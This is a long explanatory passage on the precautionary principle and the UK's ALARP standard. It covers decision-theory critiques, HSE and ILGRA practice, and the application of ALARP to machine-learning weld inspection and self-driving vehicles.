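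An authority can often avoid the dilemma by deciding in stages instead of making a single choice between yes and no. The OECD imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might refuse because of global warming, but that would also have prevented an immense rise in living standards. The regulator could instead permit a few engines, monitor their effects and tighten the rules as evidence accumulated. This approach works if harm appears gradually and officials can reverse their decision. It offers less protection against harm that is irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

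### Peterson's impossibility theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, made a more formal objection. He tried to prove that nobody can consistently combine a precautionary rule for choosing between actions with other reasonable standards of choice. His later article states the four conditions in words:

- **Precaution:** if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, prefer the other act.
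- **Archimedes:** if a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some circumstances, prefer it.
- **Total order:** a person can rank any two acts, and the rankings do not go round in a circle.

"Fatal" here means any outcome bad enough to call for precaution, and the line between fatal and non-fatal outcomes can be vague. The conditions require only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another, not exact probabilities.

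An example with invented figures shows how the contradiction arises. Suppose a patient must choose between drugs with these side effects:

| Drug | Headache | Fever | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| B | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| C | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% |

Drug B is worse than drug A, because it causes fever more often and the milder headache less often. Under the Archimedean condition, some cut in B's risk of death would exactly make up for this. Suppose that cut is half a percentage point, and call the resulting drug C. The patient then considers A and C equally good. But A is twice as likely as C to kill, so the precaution condition requires the patient to prefer C, which is a contradiction. A different cut would change the numbers in the last row, but the contradiction would remain.

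In 2006 Peterson used a weaker precaution condition, which supporters of the principle would find harder to reject. It applies only if both acts have a more than negligible chance of a fatal outcome and one is "sufficiently" more likely than the other to cause it. He made the Archimedean condition stricter to match, by requiring the compensating cut in risk to be more than negligible.

Peterson concluded that supporters should give up the precaution condition, since he regards the other three as fundamental to rational choice. Most of the dispute concerns the Archimedean condition. Boyer-Kassem points out that Peterson introduced it for this theorem and that, unlike dominance and total order, it is not a standard part of decision theory.

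Boyer-Kassem rejects the condition because it assumes that people can trade fatal outcomes against non-fatal ones. Supporters of precaution deny this because they think some outcomes are so bad that no benefit makes up for a higher chance of them. Peterson himself describes that as the intuition behind the principle. On this view the theorem proves little, because one of its premises already contradicts the principle. Steel also objects to the condition, but on the ground that nobody can say, except arbitrarily, how large a cut in the risk of catastrophe would exactly balance a given loss.

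Stewart responded with a version of the theorem that does not need an exact balance. He assumes only that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, including a catastrophe, the option distinctly more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. The precaution condition makes that option unacceptable, so the two assumptions contradict each other. Stewart does not assume dominance or total order, so his result also covers people who cannot rank all their options or compare how likely every event is.

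Supporters of a strict rule can deny that any such pair exists, but then they must reject any noticeably higher chance of catastrophe in return for better odds of a good result, however good. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) also proves results that show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

Firms make such trades whenever they apply ALARP to a risk of death. A regulator that rejected the Archimedean condition for every risk of death could not allow these trades. A regulator could instead reject the condition only for a few extreme outcomes, such as the destruction of a society, and use ALARP for the rest.

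### Other replies to the theorem

Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's framework leaves out the cases that matter most, because it requires users to list the possible outcomes of each act. Nobody could have listed ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons, or a fatal brain disease that people catch from cattle with BSE, before scientists understood that these could happen. Stewart replies that the listed outcomes can be vague and open to revision, and he doubts that the principle has any interesting use if nobody can specify outcomes at all. His reply is sound only when someone already suspects the harm.

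Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's precaution condition can recommend the more dangerous act, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each. He imagines a repair team sent to a leaking nuclear plant with a choice of two methods. The first could set off at most one of five explosions, each with a 5% chance and each fatal to the team, while the second has a single 12% chance of a fatal explosion. Peterson's condition favours the first method, because 5% is less than 12%. But the team's total chance of dying with that method is 25%, so any sensible form of precaution favours the second. Stewart's theorem avoids this objection, because Stewart counts all the ways in which an act can lead to the same catastrophe.

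Peterson would keep the principle, but as a rule about what to believe. Scientists usually take more care to avoid accepting a false claim than to avoid missing a true one, because later research builds on what they accept. He recommends that risk assessors do the opposite, because wrongly believing a substance is safe may be disastrous, while wrongly believing it is dangerous seldom is. If the doctors in the TGN1412 trial had expected a violent reaction, they would have given the drug to one volunteer at a time. But Peterson rejects reversing the burden of proof, because he thinks anyone who makes a claim should support it, whether the claim is that a product is safe or that it is dangerous.

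HSE already works partly in this way with suspected carcinogens. But a regulator that adopts a cautious belief still needs ALARP or some other rule to decide how much to spend on precautions.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

One precise form of precaution is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments on pathogens, likens the stronger versions of the precautionary principle to maximin.

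As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. Anyone who followed it would never cross a road, because the worst outcome of crossing is death. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited its use in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice. Decision-makers should use maximin only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
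- they care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner also requires the outcomes to be realistic. Otherwise an opponent could defeat any precaution by inventing a disaster that it might cause.

Suppose a village lives by fishing in a single lake, and a company offers a new fertiliser for the surrounding fields. The fertiliser may be harmless, or it may run into the lake and damage the fish. The table gives a family's yearly income in two situations.

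| Situation and choice | Fertiliser harmless | Fertiliser harmful | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, ruinous loss: allow | £31,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Small gain, ruinous loss: refuse | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Large gain, small loss: allow | £90,000 | £29,000 | £29,000 |
| Large gain, small loss: refuse | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

Maximin favours refusing the fertiliser in both situations. Refusal is reasonable when the gain is small, the loss is ruinous, and nobody can estimate how likely the damage is. The extra £1,000 would make little difference to a family that already has £30,000, while losing everything would be unacceptable. Refusal makes little sense when the gain is large and the loss is small, because the village would give up a possible £60,000 per family to avoid a possible loss of £1,000.

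The condition about probabilities matters too. If trials on hundreds of similar lakes had shown that the fertiliser almost never harmed fish, villagers who looked only at the worst outcome would be ignoring good evidence.

Gardiner's conditions remove the most absurd results, but they also mean that maximin applies to few decisions. New technologies often fail the condition about gains, because people want them for their large benefits. A new medicine might save thousands of patients, so a regulator can hardly claim to care little about the gain. Refusing the medicine also has a bad worst outcome, because some of those patients will die.

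The philosophers Bartha and DesRoches, whom Stewart discusses, object that maximin has nothing in common with ordinary decision theory. Maximin ignores probabilities, while expected utility theory ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Regulators often know the probabilities only roughly. They may be fairly sure that the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 20% but unable to give a single figure.

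For such cases Stewart considers a procedure in two steps. The decision-maker first discards any option that is not the best one at any probability in the range. Among those that remain, the decision-maker chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. Suppose a regulator has to choose between releasing, restricting and banning a product, and scores the results in points:

| Option | No disaster | Disaster | Average at 1% risk | Average at 20% risk |
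|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | 89 | −120 |
| Restrict | 40 | −100 | 38.6 | 12 |
| Ban | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Release has the highest average if the risk is 1%, and restriction does if the risk is 20%. A ban is never the best option in this range, so the regulator discards it. The lowest average is −120 for release and 12 for restriction, so the regulator restricts the product. Under maximin alone, the regulator would have banned the product.

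The decision depends on what the regulator knows about the risk. If everyone agreed that the risk was exactly 1%, the procedure would reduce to expected utility theory and the regulator would release the product. If nobody could rule out any probability from 0% to 100%, the regulator would ban the product, as under maximin.

This is a more useful form of precaution, because the regulator can relax the measure as the evidence improves. But the decision depends on who sets the range and how. An expert who persuaded the regulator to lower the top of the range from 20% to 5% would change the decision from restriction to release.

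Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that a regulator would avoid catastrophe first and compare averages only afterwards. In the example, this leads to a ban if a loss of 100 points counts as a catastrophe, and to restriction if only a loss of 1,000 does. It would satisfy people who think no benefit can make up for a catastrophe, but they would have to say how large a loss counts as one.

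### Risks of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a separate rule for "ruin", the total and irreversible failure of a system. Under this rule, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm to public health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the action. Taleb and colleagues think ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not work for such risks, because the harm from ruin may be infinite.

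Their main argument is that small chances of ruin add up over time. If a society faces a 1% chance of ruin every year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, the chance of surviving n years with a yearly risk p is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
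| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A company that loses a warehouse to fire once in a century can rebuild, so it can sensibly balance the average loss against the average profit. Ruin is different because it leaves no later years in which to recover. Separate risks of ruin also add up, as risks do across a programme of nuclear reactors. A hundred technologies, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing ruin, would together create a risk of about 1% a year.

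The argument that repeated exposure to a small risk makes ruin inevitable is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that the risk stays at the same level. If a society started with a 1% annual risk and halved it every year, its chance of never being ruined would be about 98%. An experiment with a 1% chance of ruin that is never repeated carries only that 1% risk. Neither makes ruin inevitable, though both may still be far too dangerous to accept. The argument is strongest against a permanent risk that nobody is reducing.

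Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes a one-in-a-million chance of ruin as bad as a one-in-two chance, because both have an infinite expected loss. To prefer the far safer option, an analyst would have to compare the probabilities of ruin directly, and estimates of those probabilities are usually missing.

Critics can also object that almost anything can be described as a ruin risk. An antibiotic might breed resistant bacteria that cause an unstoppable epidemic, but banning it might leave doctors defenceless against a different one. Someone could imagine a similar catastrophe for most technologies and most bans, and the principle would then forbid both, as Sunstein objects.

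Taleb and colleagues anticipate this by limiting the rule to a narrow, precisely defined class of risks, and criticise people who use precaution to justify any act of caution. They distinguish harm that stays local from harm that can spread through the whole system. A factory explosion may kill hundreds, but it does not make factories elsewhere explode, whereas a living organism can reproduce and spread. This test is sensible and excludes many everyday hazards.

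The rule's limits are less clear about how strong a suspicion must be. An authority can impose the rule on a suspected risk alone, and the proposer must then establish safety with near-certainty to escape it. If a weak suspicion is enough, a determined opponent could block a technology for a very long time. EU law is more demanding, since the court in the Pfizer case required scientific support beyond conjecture. A ruin rule with a similar requirement would be harder to abuse, but it might miss a danger that scientists had only begun to suspect.

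### False alarms and costly precautions

Philosophers can show what a rule implies, but whether precaution does more good than harm in practice also depends on how often warnings are right and what the precautions cost.

Precaution can be worthwhile even when most warnings are false alarms. Suppose a ban costs £10 million and prevents all the harm from a hazard that would otherwise cost £200 million. If regulators received 100 warnings and 10 were correct, banning everything would cost £1 billion and prevent £2 billion of harm, although 90 of the bans would have been unnecessary. The policy would break even with 5 correct warnings. If a ban instead cost £100 million, half the warnings would have to be correct for the policy to break even.

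The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published historical case studies of hazards that authorities recognised late. According to the OECD, the agency reports that in most of these cases the harm had become more widespread and varied by the time strong evidence of the cause was available. The agency therefore wants authorities to act on weaker evidence than scientists normally need to establish a cause. The cases show that delay can allow harm to grow, but they cannot show how often early warnings are correct, because they include only hazards that proved real.

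In work for the agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had presented as false alarms and concluded that very few were. Their result is a useful answer to critics who rely on such cases, but it cannot be used to estimate how often regulators raise false alarms, because the critics had chosen the cases. The classification also required judgement. Where the science is unsettled, a case that does not count as a false alarm today may later prove to be one.

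The harm from precaution is easier to see in Japan, which shut its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Electricity became more expensive as the country turned to imported fossil fuels. Matthew Neidell and his co-authors estimated how much people cut their electricity use in response, and how many more died in cold weather as a result. They concluded that the higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident.

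This supports Sunstein's point that a precaution can kill people nobody considered when adopting it. But the shutdown should be judged against the deaths that further accidents would have caused had the reactors stayed open, which nobody can observe. The number of people the accident killed is the wrong comparison, because the shutdown could not have saved them. The government could also have subsidised heating for poorer households, so the deaths that followed the shutdown were not an unavoidable result of it.

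Europe has had a similar dispute over energy policy. The European Commission at first left nuclear power out of its list of environmentally sustainable activities, then asked its research centre to examine the question. The centre reported that operators could prevent or avoid all of nuclear power's potentially harmful effects. The OECD observes that the debate still often focuses more on an extreme accident than on average risk. It suggests this may reflect other policy preferences and deep differences in how people perceive risk.

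The wording of the precautionary principle does not seem to determine how cautious governments are. Europe has the principle in a treaty, and the United States has resisted it. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared the two in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), using detailed case studies and a broader sample of risks, and found no consistent difference in how strictly they regulated. Europe had been more cautious about some risks, such as genetically modified food, and the United States about others, such as fine particles in the air.

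Such comparisons are limited because a strict rule that nobody enforces may protect people less than a mild one that inspectors enforce, and an average over many risks can give a trivial hazard the same weight as a grave one. The study measured only how strict the rules were, so it cannot show which government chose the right amount of precaution. It does suggest that politicians and regulators decide which risks to be cautious about largely for reasons other than whether their law contains the precautionary principle.

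## What happens when a risk cannot be estimated

ALARP needs at least a rough estimate of the risk, and for some new hazards nobody can make one. HSE's policy in such cases, explained in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), is to assume a plausible form of harm and assess it as if it were real. The Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), a British government group that reported to ministers, wrote similar guidelines for all departments in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002).

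### When HSE invokes precaution

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the precautionary principle only when there is good reason to expect serious harm and too much uncertainty for a normal risk assessment. Its assessors use ordinary methods when they have good data on a serious danger, and knowing little about a product is not enough to justify precaution.

Suppose a manufacturer develops a new insulating fibre. If the fibres are as thin and durable as asbestos, their similarity to a known danger is a good enough reason for precaution. If they resemble nothing in use, a sound theory of how they could cause harm can be reason enough, such as a biological explanation of how they would lodge in the lungs and scar them. HSE wants other scientists to review such a theory where necessary. Reviewers can find mistakes in the reasoning, but they usually cannot say how likely the harm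 is.

British policies differ on how bad the harm must be for the precautionary principle to apply. HSE requires the harm to be serious. ILGRA refers only to "harmful effects" and suggests judging them by their severity, whether they are reversible, how many people they affect, how far they spread and how long they last. The UK government's *Principles of Managing Risks to the Public* mention only irreversible harm. A severe but curable illness would therefore meet HSE's condition but might not meet the government's.

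ILGRA also describes the precautionary principle as narrower than "being cautionary". Regulators are cautious about a chemical plant that handles a well-known flammable gas, because an explosion could kill people nearby. But they know what the gas does, so the principle is irrelevant. ILGRA contrasts this with BSE and genetic modification, where scientists could not give conclusive answers about the risk.

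Public feeling can also make a government cautious when the science is clear. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for commercial providers of some adventure activities. According to HSE, the past risk of death was low, but society expected a very high standard of care from these providers. Under ILGRA's definition, the licensing was caution rather than precaution because the science was clear.

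### Building a scenario

Once HSE has invoked the precautionary principle, its assessors construct credible scenarios of how the hazard could cause harm. Their assumptions about consequences and likelihood can range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the degree of uncertainty. They then assess the risk and choose controls in the usual way, as if the assumptions were true. HSE concedes that this assessment is narrower than a full one, but does not consider that a serious limitation if the scenarios reflect what could happen in reality.

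ILGRA recommends preparing several scenarios, including the most likely and the worst where possible. It advises departments to lean towards caution when choosing between scenarios, but to keep their assumptions proportionate and consistent with those they make about other hazards. It also advises them to publish these assumptions so that outsiders can challenge them.

HSE treats suspected carcinogens as real ones, and the rules for them show what the resulting controls can involve. Under the regulations in force in 2001, an employer had to avoid using a hazardous substance or replace it with a safer one. If neither was reasonably practicable, the employer had to contain the substance or extract the fumes. The employer could rely on protective equipment such as masks only as a last resort.

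For a substance that might cause cancer and had no identifiable safe level, HSE normally set a maximum exposure limit based on what was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. Every employer then had to reduce exposure as far below that limit as was reasonably practicable. HSE thus treated the danger as real but still used ALARP to decide how far employers had to reduce exposure.

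The choice of worst-case scenario can decide whether a safety measure is required. Suppose the factory that wants to clean its parts with a new solvent could prevent any resulting cancers by using sealed equipment. Without it, the solvent would kill one worker in the most likely worst case and ten in the worst case possible. If preventing each death is valued at roughly £2 million, the benefit is £2 million in the first case and £20 million in the second. Equipment costing £90,000 would be worth buying in both. But if sealing the process meant rebuilding the factory for £30 million, the cost would be 15 times the benefit in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owners could refuse to rebuild in the first case but not in the second.

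### How controls tighten, and when HSE considers a ban

HSE demands stricter controls as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or could affect future generations. It has no formula for this. Its assessors add safety factors to limits on toxic substances when the data are poor or come from animals. If a new hazard resembles an existing one, they use the comparison to justify strict controls.

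HSE considers banning an activity when its benefits cannot justify its risks. This can happen when the risk is so high and hard to control that nobody can be confident any precaution would work, or when the public will not accept the risk even if experts think the controls are adequate.

HSE's examples of bans do not depend on doubtful science. Regulations of 1967 banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain because it readily turns from a solid into a vapour. A long-standing ban covers pottery glazes containing raw lead, which had poisoned many workers before manufacturers developed safer glazes. Public concern led to a ban on employing people under 18 in some work with lead. HSE described such bans as rare, partly because technology can now control most risks.

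A ban can also create new risks. If HSE banned one solvent, firms might switch to a more dangerous one, so HSE examines such side effects before imposing a ban. A ban on a widely used material, such as asbestos, leaves the existing stock in place, and someone must still remove it before demolishing a building. ILGRA calls a ban a last resort and suggests that departments also consider research, guidance, publicity and stronger enforcement. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) likewise describes the precautionary principle as a strategy for dealing carefully with uncertainty, whose outcome is "not a foregone conclusion".

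### Evidence a department must show

A department with a weak case for a new rule could misuse the precautionary principle by presenting its lack of evidence as scientific uncertainty. In January 2020 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which examines the evidence behind British regulatory proposals, published guidance on how it would check for this. The RPC warned that someone who did not fully understand the criteria in ILGRA's guidance could use them to support any intervention where there was little evidence of a problem.

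The RPC expects a department to start with evidence that harm could occur. It prefers records of actual harm, then evidence from similar products or activities, and accepts a strong theoretical argument if neither exists. A new technology has no record of harm and may have no close equivalent, so the department may have to rely on a theoretical argument.

If a department cannot estimate a risk, it must show that the harm would be bad enough to justify acting anyway. To support a claim that the harm is irreversible, it could show that undoing the harm later would be impossible or very expensive, or that later action would be much less effective. It should also consider how the proposed rule would affect innovation, investment and competition.

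The strictest requirement is that the department must show it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk well enough before it is too late to act effectively. The RPC does not accept weak evidence alone as a justification, and the department must first make every effort to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a two-year study would settle whether the new insulating fibre scars the lungs. The department should wait for the results if hardly anyone would be exposed in that time, but it has a good case for acting first if builders would put the fibre into a million homes.

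Finally, the department needs a plan to monitor and review the rule, perhaps sooner than the usual five years for secondary legislation. The review should cover the original decision to invoke the principle as well as the effects of the rule.

The RPC has limited power to enforce these standards. Departments decide whether to invoke the principle, and the RPC can criticise their reasons but does not fail a final impact assessment because of them. A minister can therefore go ahead on poor evidence.

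### ALARP and precaution compared

The table compares ALARP with the precautionary principle as HSE and ILGRA apply it.

| | ALARP | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reasonably foreseeable cause of harm | Good reason to expect serious harm, and too much uncertainty for a normal assessment |
| Evidence needed | Good practice, or an estimate of the risk | Data, likeness to a known danger, or a sound theory; no probability |
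| Burden of proof | The duty holder must show that a further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth | The authority must show good reason for concern; the burden of showing safety can then shift to whoever creates the hazard |
| Role of cost | Excuses a firm from a measure only if grossly disproportionate | The authority weighs it against the harm it has assumed |
| Treatment of benefits | The activity's benefits help decide whether its risk is tolerable, but do not excuse a firm from a reasonably practicable measure | The authority considers the benefits that a restriction would sacrifice, including innovation |
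| When the activity must stop | When nobody can bring the risk out of the unacceptable region, unless there are exceptional reasons | When no lesser measure is adequate |

The burden of proof varies more than the table shows. In ILGRA's comparison of nuclear power stations and pesticides, the applicant must supply the scientific evidence in both cases. A nuclear operator also assesses the risk, and the regulator challenges the operator to explain why it cannot reduce the risk further. With pesticides, the regulator assesses the risk and demonstrates that the product is acceptably safe. If private firms have little reason to do research that would greatly benefit society, such as research on the effects of climate change, ILGRA suggests that government departments do it.

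### Whether precaution is a separate rule

HSE's practice supports treating precaution as the form ALARP takes when uncertainty is deep. Its assessors do not switch to a different rule at a particular level of uncertainty. HSE can use a scenario in place of the missing estimate and then ask what is reasonably practicable, as it did with exposure limits for carcinogens. Bampton (2025) said in a talk on ALARP that HSE's current assessments of high risks take precautionary approaches into account. OGUK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written for the offshore oil and gas industry, also lists a "precautionary approach" alongside engineering risk assessment as a method of reaching a decision.

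Radiation protection applies ALARA even though scientists dispute the effects of low doses. *The optimisation approach of ALARA in nuclear practice* (2005) calls ALARA an early application of the precautionary principle.

Those who regard precaution as a separate rule from ALARP can cite Sandin and colleagues, who argue that the precautionary principle applies only when full scientific evidence is lacking. If the evidence is conclusive, measures against the harm count as prevention instead. ALARP has no such condition and applies even to well-understood risks, such as those from a familiar factory machine. Some versions of precaution also demand more than ALARP does. Stefánsson quotes one by the risk researcher Terje Aven, under which people must either take precautions or not carry out an activity if its consequences are serious and scientifically uncertain.

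ILGRA's guidelines do not distinguish consistently between ordinary caution and precaution. They give a failure of containment at a nuclear power station as an example of a known danger that calls for ordinary caution. Later they cite nuclear licensing as an example of a strongly precautionary approach, although its central requirement is to keep exposure as low as reasonably practicable.

The strongest argument for a separate rule is that assuming the solvent causes cancer, as HSE does, can require far more spending than gross disproportion would. Suppose the chance that it causes cancer is really 1 in 1,000, and that it would then kill one worker. The expected benefit of the £90,000 equipment is only £2,000, so the equipment costs 45 times as much as it is worth. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owners could refuse to buy it if they knew this figure. Under its assumption, HSE counts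 the full £2 million, so the owners must buy the equipment. HSE can reply that nobody knows the true chance, and that the owners could refuse only if it were below about 1 in 220.

Precaution works well enough as a part of ALARP when the harm is on the scale of one factory, because the assumed deaths still limit what a firm must spend. This limit almost disappears if the scenario is a catastrophe. Preventing a million deaths would count as a benefit of £2 trillion, and hardly any precaution would cost grossly more than that. An authority would then have to decide whether the scenario is credible and whether the activity is worth having at all, and comparing costs with benefits cannot settle either question.

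Whether precaution is part of ALARP or a separate rule for public authorities also affects who must act first. If it is part of ALARP, the factory's owners must seal their equipment as soon as they have good reason to suspect the solvent. If it is a separate rule, they might claim that they can wait until HSE sets a limit. HSE wrote its policy to explain its own decisions, and says that it generally considers a much broader range of issues than it expects employers to consider. But the courts have held that the 1974 Act covers a possibility of danger, so owners who waited for proof would risk prosecution.

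## ALARP for machine learning in industrial plants and vehicles

ALARP applies most directly to AI when a firm adds a machine learning model (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) to a system the rule already covers. A shipyard might use one to look for cracks in X-ray images of welds, and a chemical plant to predict when a pump will fail. The general duties in the 1974 Act already apply to these uses, and HSE does not treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Cedrec, a legal information service, reports that employers must also take account of cyber security threats when controlling AI risks.

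### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Engineers who write conventional safety software start from a specification of what the system must do, and can trace each requirement into the code. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the nuclear regulator ONR, explains why this method doesn't work for a learned model. Developers state only a broad requirement, such as finding the people in an image, because if they could define the right answer for every possible image, they could probably do the job without AI. The training examples serve as the specification instead.

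Errors are also harder to correct. A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code and leave the rest alone. Retraining a model may change its answer to any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly, so developers have to repeat all their tests.

Those tests prove less than they would for ordinary software. Nobody can test every possible image, and a model may fail on an image that lies between two it classified correctly. Failures are more likely on inputs that the training data represent poorly, such as the readings a plant produces when another component has broken, which is when a safety system may be needed most. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) adds that the likelihood of such failures may be very difficult to estimate and may change with each round of training.

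Firms and inspectors also have little good practice to rely on. In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency found "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. Three years later ONR still described this practice as emerging. A firm therefore has to argue its case from first principles, using probabilities that are hard to estimate.

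Adelard mainly proposes limiting the harm a model can do when it is wrong. Engineers can put hard limits on its outputs or have conventional equipment check its decisions. Adelard's risk ratings depend partly on how easily failures can be detected, so a model with a minor effect on safety is low risk if its failures are easy to detect and medium risk if they are not. It wants the nuclear industry to begin with simpler, less critical uses, and warns that in safety-critical uses the necessary restrictions could remove any advantage machine learning has over conventional equipment.

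### Comparing a model with a human inspector

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, worked out how a firm could decide whether to adopt a model. Several of them work at HSE. They define model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, with any benefits subtracted. For a finite list of situations and outputs, their formula is

model risk = sum of [Pr(situation) × Pr(output, given the situation) × impact]

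The firm calculates this total for each method it could use, including its current one, and picks the method with the lowest. If nobody acts on a model's outputs, the model poses no risk beyond the cost of developing it, so the firm must first identify which decisions depend on the model.

The paper's example is a model that sorts X-ray images of welds into four groups: sound welds, cracks, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not reach the full depth of the joint. In a test on 246 images, the model missed 2 of 64 cracks, 7 of 45 cases of porosity and none of the 60 cases of lack of penetration.

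They compared three methods. A human inspector checks every image for £350 each, and they assume that this inspector never makes a mistake. Under full automation, the firm repairs whatever the model reports. Under a hybrid method, the inspector checks only the images in which the model reports a crack or lack of penetration. The expected cost per image includes inspection, repairs and the failure of any defective weld that nobody repaired:

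| True state of the weld | Human inspector | Full automation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

In the test, the model missed 2 of 64 cracks. Di Francesco and colleagues start by treating every possible error rate as equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary result to each of the four groups. This makes the estimated chance of missing a crack 3 in 68, or 4.4%. A failure caused by a crack costs about £48,750 on average, so missed cracks add about £2,150 to the expected cost of each cracked weld. For lack of penetration, the same method gives a 1 in 64 chance of a miss, although the model missed none in the test.

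The human inspector is cheaper for every kind of defect and the hybrid method is cheaper for sound welds, so the best choice depends on how many welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid method costs less overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. In a batch of 1,000 welds, it would save about £208,000 if 950 were sound, but would cost about £88,000 more than the inspector if only 800 were.

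Assuming a perfect inspector sets the hardest standard for the model, since real inspectors get tired and make mistakes. But the analysis assumes that future welds will look like the test images. If the firm changed its steel or its X-ray equipment, the measured error rates might no longer apply. Di Francesco and colleagues want firms to monitor for such changes and reassess the risk.

### When to stop testing

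A firm could reduce its uncertainty by testing the model further. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate what this is worth by taking the expected cost of the best method given current knowledge and subtracting the expected cost if the firm could learn the model's true error rates before choosing. For 100 images showing lack of penetration, the difference is £5,107. For sound welds it is zero, because knowing the error rates better would not be expected to change the choice of method.

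They conclude that model risk is ALARP once the cost of further verification would exceed its benefit. This implies a disproportion factor of 1, whereas HSE's test requires a firm to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

In the weld example, if all the defects were cracks, the hybrid method would be cheaper once 87.2% of welds were sound. But if the failure costs all represented harm to people and a factor of 10 applied, the firm could replace the perfect inspector only once about 98.6% of welds were sound. The method is a good way to organise the evidence, but a firm that stopped at break-even might not have met its legal duty.

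### What regulators have told firms

In May 2026 ONR published the findings of a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear firms examined proposed uses of AI before anyone applied for approval (ONR 2026). Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C proposed using AI for the same task of checking welds. A model would clear most images, and a radiographer would review those with serious defects and only a sample of the rest. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) estimates that this could save about £20 million on a typical new power station.

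The firms aim to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence, which is the industry's current standard. The rule of three gives the amount of testing required. If a system has a chance p of failing in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A run of n trials with no failures therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a miss rate below 10%, the firms need to test the system on about 30 defects without it missing any.

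The model that Di Francesco and colleagues tested would meet this standard for lack of penetration and, despite missing two cracks, for cracks, but not for porosity. Even 30 examples of one defect may be hard to find, because good manufacturers produce few defects. ONR suggests that firms consider artificial images or images from other applications, though either might differ from images of the welds the model will check.

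ONR found no fundamental reason these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. It expects firms to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of a plant, and to consider whether staff will lose the skills they need when the AI fails. Where a model's reliability is very uncertain, ONR advises firms to start with stricter controls and relax them as they gain experience. HSE uses precaution within ALARP in a similar way.

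HSE's guidance is less developed. Whittaker reports in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive’s regulated sectors?* that HSE's May 2025 study of how industry uses AI relied on firms' own survey answers. HSE has since researched AI in major-hazard plants with support from the government's AI Security Institute, and plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI.

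### The standard for automated vehicles

Britain chose a different test for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under section 2, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), these must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

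The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets the draft minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS.

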